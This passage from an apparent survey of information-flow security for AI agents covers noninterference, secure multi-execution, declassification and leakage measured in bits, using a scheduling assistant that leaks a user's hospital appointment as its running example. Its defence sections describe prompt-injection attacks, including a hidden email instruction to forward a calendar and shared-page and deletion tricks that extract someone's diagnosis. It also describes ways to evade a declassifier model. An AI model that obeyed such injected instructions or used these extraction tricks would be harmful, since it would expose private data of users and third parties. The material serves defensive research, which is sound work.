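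A modeller could include this connection by treating Ana as part of the system, with her illness as a high input and her posts as low outputs. The system then violates noninterference, but the violation occurs when she posts, even if nobody ever reads her posts. If the modeller leaves Ana outside the system, there is no violation, so the profiling itself doesn't violate noninterference under either model.

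An AI that uses only public data can satisfy noninterference and still breach a person's boundary, provided that the boundary covers what others may infer about her as well as what they may read. Counting every inference as a breach would be unreasonable, since a colleague who sees Ana's arm in plaster can hardly avoid concluding that she broke it. An agent that searches years of Ana's posts to tell her employer about her health differs in effort, recipient and purpose. A rule that separates the two cases has to refer to all three, and the definition of noninterference includes none of them.

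## Comparing runs: hyperproperties and secure multi-execution

Suppose Ana asks a consultant to check her assistant, and the consultant reads last week's log. The employer asked for a free day, and the assistant found a Monday appointment in the calendar and replied "Tuesday". An assistant that looks for the first free day violates noninterference, while one that opens the calendar but always says "Tuesday" satisfies it. Both would leave this log, so to tell which kind Ana has, the consultant needs to know what the assistant would have said if the appointment had been on another day.

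### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider supplied the vocabulary for this problem in *Hyperproperties* (2008) and developed the theory in a longer version (2009). A trace is the record of one run of a system. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce is in the set. One example is a rule against writing to the network after reading a file. An auditor can check each log separately, and one log with the forbidden write proves the system breaks the rule.

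A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each describing the complete behaviour of one permitted system. If *T* is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system satisfies a trace property *P* when *T* ⊆ *P*, and a hyperproperty *H* when *T* ∈ *H*. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether a system may produce one trace depends on which others it can produce. A limit on a service's average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, since one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

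Two finite runs with the same low inputs and different low outputs prove that a deterministic system violates noninterference. For Ana's assistant, one run with a Monday appointment and one with a Wednesday appointment are enough, and nothing the assistant does later can undo the difference between its replies. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset the system at any time and start a new run. The outside researchers whom Tschantz and colleagues considered could not do that, which is one reason they had no reliable test.

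Proving that a system satisfies noninterference is harder, because every relevant pair of runs must agree. Analysts who have the code can use self-composition, which joins a program to a copy of itself with every variable renamed. They then prove that if the low variables of the two halves match at the start, they match at the end, whatever the high variables contain. This turns a claim about two runs into a claim about one run of a larger program. Clarkson and Schneider proved that a similar reduction, using *k* copies, works for any hyperproperty whose violations always show up in at most *k* finite traces. Li and colleagues point out that such reasoning needs an adequate model of both runs. The code of an agent's tool may not provide one, because it leaves out how the agent chooses the tool's inputs.

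Some violations cannot be proved by any finite test. Suppose the assistant never replies when the appointment is on Monday. However long the consultant waits, the reply could still arrive later, so no finite pair of logs proves that the assistant's silence depends on the secret.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two different replies don't prove interference. An assistant that ignores the calendar and names a random weekday could say "Tuesday" in one run and "Monday" in another. Testers have to compare the probabilities of the low traces, as Garby and colleagues do in their theorem, but can only estimate those probabilities from repeated runs. Suppose the assistant books one of Ana's free days at random and her appointment is on Tuesday. An assistant that picked at random from all five weekdays would avoid Tuesday fourteen times in a row only about 4% of the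 time. Fourteen bookings without a Tuesday are therefore good evidence of interference, but not proof.

Removing some of a system's behaviour can also violate a hyperproperty, though it can never violate a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original was allowed to do, yet it reveals the secret. Making an agent more predictable can therefore create a leak.

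### Secure multi-execution

In 2010, Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed a way to enforce noninterference by running a program several times, once for each security level. With two levels, it works as follows:

1. The system starts a low copy and a high copy of the same program.
2. When the low copy asks for a high input, the system gives it a fixed default value. The high copy gets the real value.
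3. The system carries out an output only if it comes from the copy at the output's own level. It ignores the high copy's low outputs and the low copy's high outputs.
4. When the high copy needs a low input, it waits until the low copy has read that input and then uses the same value.

Without the last rule, a web page that asks "Are you sure?" would put the question to the user twice.

Every low output comes from the low copy, which never receives a high input, so changing the high inputs cannot change the low outputs. This holds whatever the program does, even if someone wrote it to leak, so nobody has to analyse the code. For example, a script in a webmail page might put the text of the user's email into the address of an image that the browser requests from another site. Under secure multi-execution, the low copy can request only an address built from a default value. The high copy reads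 the email, but its request never goes out.

The method also prevents leaks through timing, as long as the low copy never waits for the high copy. Devriese and Piessens proved this for a small deterministic language, using a scheduler that finishes the low copy before it starts the high one.

Devriese and Piessens proved that whenever a program that satisfies noninterference would normally finish, it has the same inputs and outputs under secure multi-execution. Its low outputs do not depend on high inputs, so the low copy still produces the correct ones when given default values in place of those inputs. Neither analysing a program in advance nor monitoring a single run can both stop every leak and leave every secure program unchanged.

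Secure multi-execution requires extra computing. In tests on JavaScript benchmarks with two levels, running the copies one after the other generally took at least twice as long as a normal run. Running them in parallel on a two-core computer added 2% to 25% to the time and 50% to 100% to the memory. One artificial benchmark ran faster than normal because it spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs, and the two copies could wait at the same time. More levels need more copies, so if a label is a set of permitted readers, Ana's assistant would need a copy for each different audience.

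### Ana's assistant in two copies

With an empty calendar as the default, the low copy finds no appointment and replies "Monday" to the employer. It gives the same answer every week, so the employer learns nothing about the hospital. But any fixed answer is sometimes wrong, and this one double-books Ana when her appointment is on Monday. The high copy computes the right day, but its reply never reaches the employer.

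Other defaults lead to other fixed answers. A made-up Monday appointment would make the low copy output "Tuesday" every week, and a full calendar would make it output that Ana has no free days. The default must not depend on the secret. If the calendar service hides the hospital entry behind a block marked "private", the low copy's input still reveals which day is taken. Each copy also needs its own memory, or a note that the high copy saves about the hospital could reach the low copy a week later.

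Devriese and Piessens suggest warning the user when the high copy would have sent something different from what the low copy sent. Ana may see such a warning, since the secret is hers. She would learn from it that her employer now expects her on Monday, and she could ask the hospital for another day. If she moved the meeting instead, she would herself be giving her employer a clue to the secret.

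### Regenerating an answer from permitted sources

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use a second run to loosen the label on a language model's answer. This is the regeneration method that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes. The model first answers from all the retrieved documents, some of which may be secret or untrusted. The system then estimates how likely the same answer would be if the model had only the documents that a looser label allows. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the system accepts the looser label and replaces the original answer with a new one that the model generates from those documents alone.

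The final step protects the content of the answer even if the search for a label overlooks a document that mattered or is misled by an attacker's text. The new answer may then be worse, but the model still produces it only from documents that the label allows.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2 models. In 20 short agent conversations where a looser label was possible, the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the models which sources they had relied on worked in only 9 and 16, respectively. On questions about pairs of news articles, the smaller model found the looser label in 57% of the 647 cases that allowed one. If every document has its own label, the number of model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents, but with only two labels, a few calls are enough. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents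 the system from loosening the label.

The method resembles secure multi-execution, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, but it does not guarantee noninterference for secrets. Secure multi-execution always sends the low copy's answer, whereas here the secret affects whether an answer gets a low label. Suppose the employer asks whether Ana is free on Wednesday. If she is, the full calendar and an empty one both lead to "yes", and the reply goes out. If she is at the hospital, the full calendar leads to "no", which is unlikely with an empty one. The reply keeps its high label, the system blocks it, and the employer can infer the appointment from the missing reply.

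If the system knows the recipient in advance, it can skip the search and use only documents the recipient may read. This removes the signal, but Ana's assistant then goes back to naming Monday every week.

### Masked re-execution

A second run can also be used to detect leaks. Devriese and Piessens describe an earlier system, TightLip, that started a lookalike of any process that opened a confidential file. The lookalike received a version of the file without the secrets, and TightLip compared the two processes' requests to the operating system. Some recent defences against prompt injection similarly compare two runs of a language model.

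*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent's real run with a masked run, which keeps all the tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as an instruction to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward her calendar to a stranger. If the agent follows that instruction, both runs will try to forward the calendar. The match suggests that the instruction came from the email and not from Ana, so MELON stops the agent before it acts. MELON compares the real run's tool calls with all the masked run's calls so far, because the masked run has no task to finish and may reach the attacker's instruction sooner.

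On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 16.06% of cases without a defence and 0.24% with MELON. Without an attack, the agent completed 80.41% of tasks without MELON and 68.04% with it. Repeating the user's request in the prompt raised completion with MELON to 76.29%. The method roughly doubles the cost of model calls. It raised false alarms on nine harmless tasks, in all of which the user asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list. Of 66 attacks that escaped detection, about 73% worked through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, which MELON misses because it checks only tool calls.

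The full title of the MELON paper includes the phrase "provable defense". The proof concerns a version with many masked runs, each using a different neutral request. Its error bound requires the runs' mistakes to be independent, which is unlikely when one model produces all the runs.

The integrity version of noninterference fixes the user's request and varies the untrusted data. MELON does the reverse, so it does not test noninterference directly. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines the direct test, which fixes the trusted instruction and the permitted leakage, changes the untrusted data, and checks whether a protected feature of the response or action changes.

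*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this test. Its shadow run keeps the user's request but receives rewritten tool results. The rewriting turns structured data into plain sentences, changes commands into reports of what the text says, and weakens claims that one step requires another. AttriGuard allows a tool call only if the shadow run proposes an equivalent one. Because the model's output is random, the two runs rarely match exactly, so another language model judges whether calls to the same tool with different details are equivalent.

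No standard attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo, and task completion fell by only about 3%. The evaluation excluded tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine an action, the kind that caused MELON's false alarms. Attackers who knew the defence and could tune their text against it succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences tested. There is no proof that AttriGuard will resist stronger attacks. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one passage at a time to measure its influence on the action. If two passages carry the same malicious instruction, removing either one may change little.

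Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, also considers noninterference too strong for useful agents, and instead compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted content. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. Using a proof assistant, Dongol proved or refuted this property for several agent designs. Because the property concerns resistance to attackers, it does not count leaks that the task itself causes. A reference version of Ana's assistant would also read her calendar and name her first free day, so the assistant could be relatively secure and still reveal her appointment.

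### Runs that nobody can repeat

MELON and AttriGuard never carry out the actions that their second run proposes, which makes that run harmless but limits what it can test. He et al. found that a second run planning independently drifts away from the real run as small, harmless differences in planning add up. They therefore give it the real run's past actions at every step, so each comparison covers only the next action. If an attacker's text shaped an earlier action that AttriGuard allowed, the second run inherits that action too.

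Comparing complete runs requires returning the world to its starting state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this in a deterministic test environment whose state is a simple data structure. Before changing anything, it repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. Because the model's output is random, it also replays the agent's original action as a control, which shows how often the outcome changes by chance. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent and its controlled environment to an earlier point, using logged tool results instead of running the tools again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers must measure how closely a replay agrees with the original run, and finds that several earlier studies did not report this.

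A tester cannot restore Ana's employer to an earlier state in this way. To test the assistant on a second appointment day, the tester would have to make the employer forget the first email and then ask again. The log contains only the employer's answer to "Tuesday", not how they would have answered "Monday". The tester could simulate the employer, but the results would depend on how well the simulation matched the real person.

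Secure multi-execution does not need to repeat anything, because only the low copy writes to the employer. Devriese and Piessens treat an action that returns a result as an input. The copy at the action's own level performs it once, and higher copies reuse the result. An email that gets a reply fits this rule, but the rule causes problems when the two copies would have sent different emails. Suppose the low copy offers Monday and the employer accepts. The high copy, which would have offered Tuesday, receives an acceptance of an offer it never made. If the high copy needs the answer to a question that the low copy never asks, it waits forever.

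Language models make such mismatches more common, because two copies may write different messages by chance even when no secret is involved. The proof that secure programs keep their normal behaviour covers only deterministic programs. A designer could show the high copy what the low copy sent, since low data may flow to high. The high copy would then know about the Monday meeting and could ask the hospital to move the appointment.

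Models may also fill in what a second run leaves out. Zhu and colleagues found that when they simply deleted the user's request, the model could treat the remaining tool results as examples and make plausible tool calls. A similar effect can mislead a test for secrecy. Suppose Ana has mentioned a Monday scan in a message thread that her employer can read. A tester hides her calendar and reruns the assistant. The assistant infers the appointment from the thread and gives Tuesday as her first free day, as it did in the real run, so the calendar seems to have had no influence. But if the hospital moves the scan to Wednesday and only the calendar changes, the assistant will answer Monday.

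One matching pair of runs is therefore weak evidence, because noninterference requires the same reply for every possible calendar. Secure multi-execution would meet this requirement. The low copy would see only the thread, so it would say "Tuesday" both before and after the change, and the employer would learn nothing beyond what the thread had already revealed.

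## Permitted releases: declassification

Secure multi-execution keeps Ana's calendar secret by never letting it affect a reply, so the assistant will sometimes offer her employer a day when she is at the hospital. To be useful, the assistant must be allowed to reveal part of the secret. Such a deliberate release is called declassification, and noninterference forbids it. Noninterference rejects a program that publishes the average of secret salaries. It also rejects every password checker, because even a failed login shows that the password is not the one typed. It is hard to allow the intended release without allowing others.

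### What, who, where and when

*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts the many proposed definitions by the aspect of a release each controls. Some limit what a program may release, such as four digits of a customer's card number for a shop's records. Others limit who may release it, for instance by naming an owner in the data's label and letting only that owner lower the label. A third group limits where the release happens, for instance by letting secret data reach the public only through one designated component. The rest limit when it happens. For example, a vendor may release a software key only after confirming payment. Ana might allow her assistant to reveal whether she is free on Monday (what), on her authority alone (who), through the scheduling tool (where), and only after someone has proposed a meeting (when).

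A policy that controls one aspect of declassification can fail through another. For example, a shop may release only four digits of a card number per purchase without controlling who chooses them. An attacker who asks for different digits at each purchase will eventually collect the whole number.

Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to the list but decided against it, because designers settle the reason for a release before anyone writes code. With an agent, the user supplies the reason along with each request.

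### Delimited release

The best-known definition of the "what" kind is delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, proposed in 2004. The programmer marks certain expressions in the program as licensed for release. Let *s* be a starting state, *q*(*s*) the state in which the program finishes, and low(·) the part of a state that the observer can see. The program satisfies delimited release if, for any two starting states *s*₁ and *s*₂ from which it finishes,

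low(*s*₁) = low(*s*₂) and *e*(*s*₁) = *e*(*s*₂) for every licensed expression *e*, together imply low(*q*(*s*₁)) = low(*q*(*s*₂)).

Two secrets that agree on everything licensed must look alike to the observer. If nothing is licensed, the definition reduces to noninterference.

Suppose the only licensed expression is "is the appointment on Monday?" The answer is "no" for Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, so the assistant must behave identically for those four days but may behave differently for Monday. The original assistant names Ana's first free day, so it replies "Tuesday" if the appointment is on Monday and "Monday" otherwise. It therefore satisfies delimited release, and it always names a free day. An assistant that names her last free day violates the same policy, because it replies "Friday" if the appointment is on Thursday and "Thursday" if it is on Friday, and the licence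 does not allow it to distinguish those days.

A licence therefore divides the possible secrets into groups. The observer may learn which group the secret is in, but not which member of the group it is. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that two expressions are the same licence if they divide the secrets in the same way. If a programmer licenses an encrypted version of Ana's appointment, and each day has its own encrypted form, the licence puts each of the five days in its own group. The definition then permits the assistant to send the day itself, because it ignores how hard it is to undo the encryption.

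### Extracting more than intended

Attackers can also misuse a legitimate release, an attack Sabelfeld and Myers call laundering. In one of their examples, a program may publish the average of several salaries. An attacker changes the program so that it first copies one employee's salary over all the others, so the published "average" is that person's salary. Delimited release rejects the altered program because the policy evaluates the licensed expression, here the average, on the original data. If two employees earn 2 and 3, or 3 and 2, the average is 2.5 either way, so the program's public output must be the same in both cases. The altered program publishes 2 in one case and 3 in the other.

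Another example is an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. An attacker can find the balance by trying a price of 8, then 4, 2 and 1, and subtracting the price from the balance after each "yes". A balance of 11 gives "yes", "no", "yes", "yes". Delimited release rejects this program too, because the licence covers only one comparison with the starting price.

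The definition does not stop the trackers that exposed Dodd's salary. Her salary is the difference between two totals, and any two sets of salaries that agree on both totals also agree on that difference, so a policy that permits releasing both totals also permits releasing her salary, even if its author did not notice.

Delimited release also treats every licensed expression as released, so it cannot express a choice among them. For example, Ana cannot tell her assistant to answer about only one day, chosen by the employer. *A Logical Account of Secure Declassification* (Banerjee and Naumann, 2006) offers a more flexible method that attaches conditions to separate pieces of a program. Each condition specifies what two runs must agree on before a piece executes for them to agree on its result. Conditions can also refer to past events. In the paper's hospital example, a doctor may release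 a patient's HIV status to nurses after making a log entry, and a nurse may pass it to an insurer only if the doctor's entry exists and the nurse adds another.

For a policy that allows a choice of what to release, they give the example of a card player who may reveal one card of a hand. Their condition is that two runs must give the same result if the hands share the first card or share the second. This is too strict because it forbids the release it was meant to allow. Two hands can share the second card but differ in the first, so a program that reveals the first card will give different results for them. A correct version would first fix which card is revealed, then compare only hands that share that card.

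*Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) defines a release policy directly as what an observer may learn. The observer's knowledge is the set of inputs still possible given everything the observer has seen. Each output may shrink this set, but no further than the policy allows. Suppose Ana's appointment is on Wednesday and the licence again concerns Monday. The reply "Monday" leaves four possible days for the appointment, which the policy permits. An assistant that named her first two free days would reply "Monday and Tuesday", which leaves only three and violates the policy.

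The definition repairs a 2018 paper that Naumann co-wrote, whose main proof had a serious flaw. Naumann used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to produce a computer-checkable proof, which exposed further errors in the correction announced in 2018. People can judge such a policy by the program's inputs and outputs, without studying its code, but they still have to decide whether the policy is wise. Naumann notes that allowing fewer than ten password guesses is unacceptable if there are too few possible passwords. Ana's secret, with only five possible values, has the same weakness. The proof covers only deterministic programs, which excludes most uses of language models.

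### Four principles

With so many definitions available, Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles for checking them:

- **Semantic consistency:** Rewriting a part of the program that contains no declassification, without changing what it does, should not change the verdict. A definition called admissibility fails this test. Suppose its policy allows a secret *h* to leave only through a function *f*, and *f* happens to return its input unchanged. A program that outputs *f*(*h*) passes and one that outputs *h* fails, although they do the same thing.
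- **Conservativity:** For a program with no declassification, the definition should agree with noninterference. One definition fails because it relies on an automatic checker, which rejects a program that changes a public value only if a secret is greater than itself. That never happens, so the program leaks nothing.
- **Monotonicity of release:** Adding a licence to a secure program should not make it insecure. This fails if a definition assumes that observers can see each act of declassification. A program might then declassify something harmless only when the secret is 42, and the act itself would reveal the secret.
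- **Non-occlusion:** A licence should not hide some other leak. Consider a rule that accepts a program if any two runs either look alike or include a declassification in at least one of them. The rule meets the other three principles, but after one licensed release the program may leak anything. Applied to Ana's assistant, it would let her approval of one email cover everything the assistant sent afterwards.

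Delimited release fails non-occlusion because it collects licences from the whole program, including parts that never run. A release licensed in a branch that is never taken therefore becomes acceptable everywhere else. *Localized Delimited Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) addresses such problems by controlling both what a program releases and where. Sabelfeld and Sands do not consider principles such as non-occlusion compulsory, but they treat a failure as a sign of possible vulnerability.

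### Robust declassification

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to control who influences a release. A system is robust if an attacker who can interfere with it learns no more than one who only watches. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate this with a program that publishes a secret if a switch is on. An attacker who can flip the switch decides whether the program releases anything, and one who can replace the secret with a different one decides what it releases. The program is robust only if an attacker can do neither.

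An assistant that tells the employer whether Ana is free on any day the employer names is not robust, because the employer chooses what it reveals. If the assistant may only reveal whether she is free on Monday, the employer can no longer choose the day but still decides whether to ask. A strictly robust assistant would have to release Ana's Monday availability every week, whether or not the employer asks, or never.

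Password checkers have the same problem, because the person logging in chooses the guess. Myers and colleagues therefore added endorsement, an explicit decision to trust untrusted data, and defined qualified robustness, a weaker property that allows outsiders limited influence over a release. LLMbda also provides endorsement.

Robustness does not limit the amount released. An assistant that emailed Ana's whole calendar to everyone each morning would be robust, because no outsider could affect the email. Delimited release would reject that assistant but accept one whose permitted answer the employer could trigger at will. A policy for Ana needs to limit both what is released and who can influence the release.

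### A language model as the declassifier

All these definitions assume that someone has written the licences before the program runs. A programmer can do this for a password checker, but nobody can list in advance everything that Ana might want her assistant to tell people. A language model could instead decide what the assistant may tell them.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) first showed how declassification goes wrong when the agent itself decides what to release. In its running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife, Emily, wants it. A published defence instructs the agent to obtain Mark's consent whenever it receives a request for information, so Emily avoids making one. In one attack, she sends a shared page with a blank section for Jane's notes. In another, she sends a mixture of true and false entries about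 Mark and instructs the agent to delete the false ones. The agent never writes down a secret in the second attack, but the entries it leaves are the true ones. Against this defence, the shared page obtained 52.2% of the sensitive items and the deletion attack 75.6%, while older attacks had obtained at most 3.0%.

The paper's own system, FlowSeal, moves the check outside the agent. Each sensitive record carries a label naming its owner. Ordinary code intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share and looks up the recipient. If the owner has not approved the recipient, a separate language model receives only the proposed text and the protected records that the agent may have used, and outputs either "safe" or "blocked". This model never receives Emily's messages, and the agent can't skip the check.

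FlowSeal reduced the success rate of the shared-page attack to 0.5% and of the deletion trick to 2.3%. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best competing defence. When Shim and colleagues replaced its isolated model with a rule that approved everything, the shared-page attack obtained 24.9% of items. A rule that blocked everything reduced task completion to zero.

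The isolated model is instructed to approve a text only if nothing in it derives from a protected record, so it has no authority to declassify anything. It is meant to clear texts that the join rule restricts needlessly, such as the note from Ana's assistant about a broken printer. The reply "Tuesday" derives from her calendar, so the model should block it, and the agent would then have to ask Ana. In a test where owners always consented if asked, FlowSeal's agents made only 32.7% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents under the other defences. This was partly because FlowSeal's agents asked less often.

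### What the guarantee covers

FlowSeal provably prevents text derived from a protected record from reaching an unapproved recipient unless the isolated model wrongly approves it. The proof establishes that every message goes through the check, but not that the check is right. *GIF*, which also uses a language model as its declassifier, leaves a formal account of such decisions to future work.

The measured error rates do not fill this gap. If each attempt at the deletion trick succeeded independently with a probability of 2.3%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may make the same decision each time, but an attacker can change tactics after each failure. Shim and colleagues report that paraphrased secrets sometimes get through, and suggest that an attacker could split one fact across several harmless-looking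 messages.

By the standard of robust declassification, a weakness also remains. The isolated model does not see Emily's messages, but it reads text that the agent wrote after reading them, so Emily can influence its input and could pass it instructions that way. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider, arguing that recent models resist it much better.

The model's decision can also leak information. FlowSeal does not explain refusals, but a missing message can reveal as much here as it did to Ana's employer.

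### Narrow releases

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) leaves less to the model's judgement by requiring the application's developer to write a finite set of possible disclosures for each kind of exchange. In an example close to Ana's, one agent knows when a user is free and why, and a coordinating agent needs only a meeting time. The possible disclosures include a full explanation, an edited summary and a single time. The system discards any that break the rules or don't share enough for the task, then chooses the least risky of the rest.

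Each disclosure also has a contract specifying its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and expiry time, and whether anyone may forward it or save it to memory. In the example, the coordinating agent may use the meeting time for one turn but may not store or forward it. A monitor enforces the contract at every later step.

Xu and colleagues measured the value of contracts by comparing MNC with a declassifier that released the same text without a contract. That declassifier allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding or saving the text, while MNC allowed 0.4%. A simpler monitor that lacked MNC's method for selecting disclosures allowed 0.8%, so most of the improvement does not depend on choosing the text well.

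In tests with three small, older language models, agents using MNC succeeded on 56.7% of complete tasks, compared with 37.3% when agents shared everything. Access to the agents' internal messages improved an attacker's accuracy in guessing secrets by 32.6 percentage points under full sharing and by 3.5 points under MNC. MNC works less well when the task requires sensitive evidence. On 400 such cases, success fell from 86.5% with full sharing to 68.4% with MNC, while forbidden disclosures fell from 58.4% to 4.2%.

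MNC's disclosures are minimal only among the candidates the developer wrote, so someone must still foresee what kinds of exchange will occur. Contracts also bind only the software the monitor controls, so Ana's employer can still remember "Tuesday" and repeat it.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) concerns integrity rather than secrecy, and it gives the model even less authority. A model may propose a value that it found in untrusted text, but only trusted code can turn it into a release, after checking its type and destination. An agent may therefore take the path of the file to repair from an error log, but not the choice of tool or a manager's approval of the change. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got through, and agents completed 231 tasks safely. The guarantee depends on the checking code, so if its author approves a harmful kind of change,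 the system will carry it out.

The same design would work for Ana's secret. A short piece of trusted code could read her calendar and return only her first free day. The model would decide whether to call the code but would never see the calendar. The licensed expression is then known exactly, and nothing the employer writes can make the code return more. But the code answers only that one question, so if the employer asks whether Ana could travel on Thursday, someone has to write another function or ask her.

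*Agent libOS* takes the second approach for highly sensitive data. A person approves one particular message, from specified sources to a specified recipient, and the approval expires when the system sends the message. The original data keeps its label, so the approval does not extend to later messages.

### Consent for someone else's information

A licence is a form of consent, so it matters who can grant one. In the example of Mark's diagnosis, the information is about Mark, but Jane's agent holds it. In one earlier attack, Emily impersonates Mark and sends Jane a message giving permission. FlowSeal accepts approval only from the person registered as the record's owner, and a summary of two records needs approval for both.

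Software can more easily find out who sent or stored a record than whom it is about. Shim and colleagues suggest inferring ownership from existing data, such as the sender of an email or the access list of a document. If Ana emails a friend about her sister's illness, this method could register Ana as the owner, although the secret is her sister's. Alternatively, they suggest that the person a record is about register it by hand if it is sensitive, but Ana's sister may not know the email exists.

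Some facts concern more than one person. Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld developed a version of delimited release for parties who do not trust each other and cannot authorize releases for one another. A genetic test that reveals Ana's inherited condition also reveals something about her brother. If a release needs permission from both of them, he can stop her from telling her own doctor. If permission from either is enough, she can tell his employer.

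## Measuring leakage in bits

Declassification relaxes noninterference by limiting which facts may leave a system, while quantitative information flow limits how much information may leave, whatever its subject. Researchers usually measure leakage in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) notes that noninterference is the special case in which leakage is zero. Ana might, for instance, allow her assistant to reveal one bit about the day of her appointment.

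### Shannon leakage and min-entropy leakage

The older measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If a secret *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), an observer's uncertainty about it is its entropy:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Leakage is the entropy before the observer sees an output *Y*, minus the average entropy afterwards:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

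This difference is the mutual information of *X* and *Y*, which Critch's measures of flow across a person's boundary also use.

Suppose Ana's employer considers all five days equally likely for her appointment, so the uncertainty is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The original assistant names her first free day. One time in five it replies "Tuesday", which leaves no uncertainty. Four times in five it replies "Monday", which leaves four equally likely days, or 2 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.6 bits, so the reply leaks 0.72 bits on average. Naming the day of the appointment would leak all 2.32 bits.

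These figures roughly match the number of yes-or-no questions the employer would still need to find the day. If each question can cover several days at once, the employer needs 2.4 questions on average without the assistant's reply and 1.6 with it.

In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed a different measure, in a paper that Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reprints in part. Smith began with vulnerability, the chance that an observer's best single guess is right:

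*V*(*X*) = max *p*(*x*), and after the output, *V*(*X* | *Y*) = Σ *p*(*y*) max *p*(*x* | *y*).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ [*V*(*X* | *Y*) / *V*(*X*)], the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises the chance of guessing the secret. Before the reply, the employer guesses Ana's day correctly with probability 1/5. Afterwards, the probability is 1 if the reply was "Tuesday" and 1/4 if it was "Monday", which averages to 2/5. The chance has doubled, so the reply leaks 1 bit. Smith proved that when a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, this leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Ana's assistant has two possible replies, so this result also gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

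### Why the measures disagree

Smith used two programs to show how much the two measures can differ. Both take a 64-bit secret, with every value equally likely. The first outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure, the first program leaks about 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second always leaves 2⁵⁵ equally likely values. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

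Shannon's measure averages over outputs, so many harmless outputs can hide a rare total disclosure. It suits an observer who will keep searching and for whom each bit shortens the search. Min-entropy suits an observer who gets one guess. It also limits the success of a few guesses, since *m* guesses succeed with at most *m* times the probability of one. But min-entropy gives almost the same score to Smith's first program and to a program that always reveals everything except the last three bits of the secret, although an observer of the second program never learns the secret exactly. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the choice between the two measures as a long-standing debate.

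Both measures also assume that the observer wants the exact secret. Alvim (2018) points out that an observer may profit from guessing only a part or a property of it. Gain functions, which Alvim and others developed, allow for this. A gain function *g*(*w*, *x*) gives the observer's gain from making guess *w* when the secret is *x*. Vulnerability becomes the best expected gain:

*V*g(*X*) = max over *w* of Σ *p*(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*).

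The leakage is again the logarithm of the average value after the output divided by the value before. If *g* is 1 for naming the exact secret and 0 otherwise, this is Smith's measure.

Suppose the employer cares only whether Ana will be away on Monday. Without a reply, the best guess is "no", which is right four times in five. The reply answers this question with certainty, so it leaks log₂(5/4), or 0.32 bits, about it. An employer who cares only about Friday would guess "no" and be right four times in five, with or without the reply. The reply leaks nothing to that employer, even though it rules out some days.

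All these figures depend on the probabilities the observer starts with, called the prior. Capacity removes that dependence by taking the worst case. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) defines Shannon capacity as the largest mutual information over all priors:

*C* = max over *p* of *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Min-capacity is the same maximum for min-entropy leakage. For Ana's assistant both are 1 bit, because it has only two replies.

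### The price of a true answer

Every assistant that always names a free day violates noninterference, but we can compare these assistants by measuring their leakage in bits. The table assumes that the five days are equally likely and that the employer asks once.

| Assistant's reply | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Capacity (Shannon) | Employer's chance of guessing the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
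| Always "Monday" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| A free day at random | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 25% |
| The first free day | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| The day of the appointment | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 100% |

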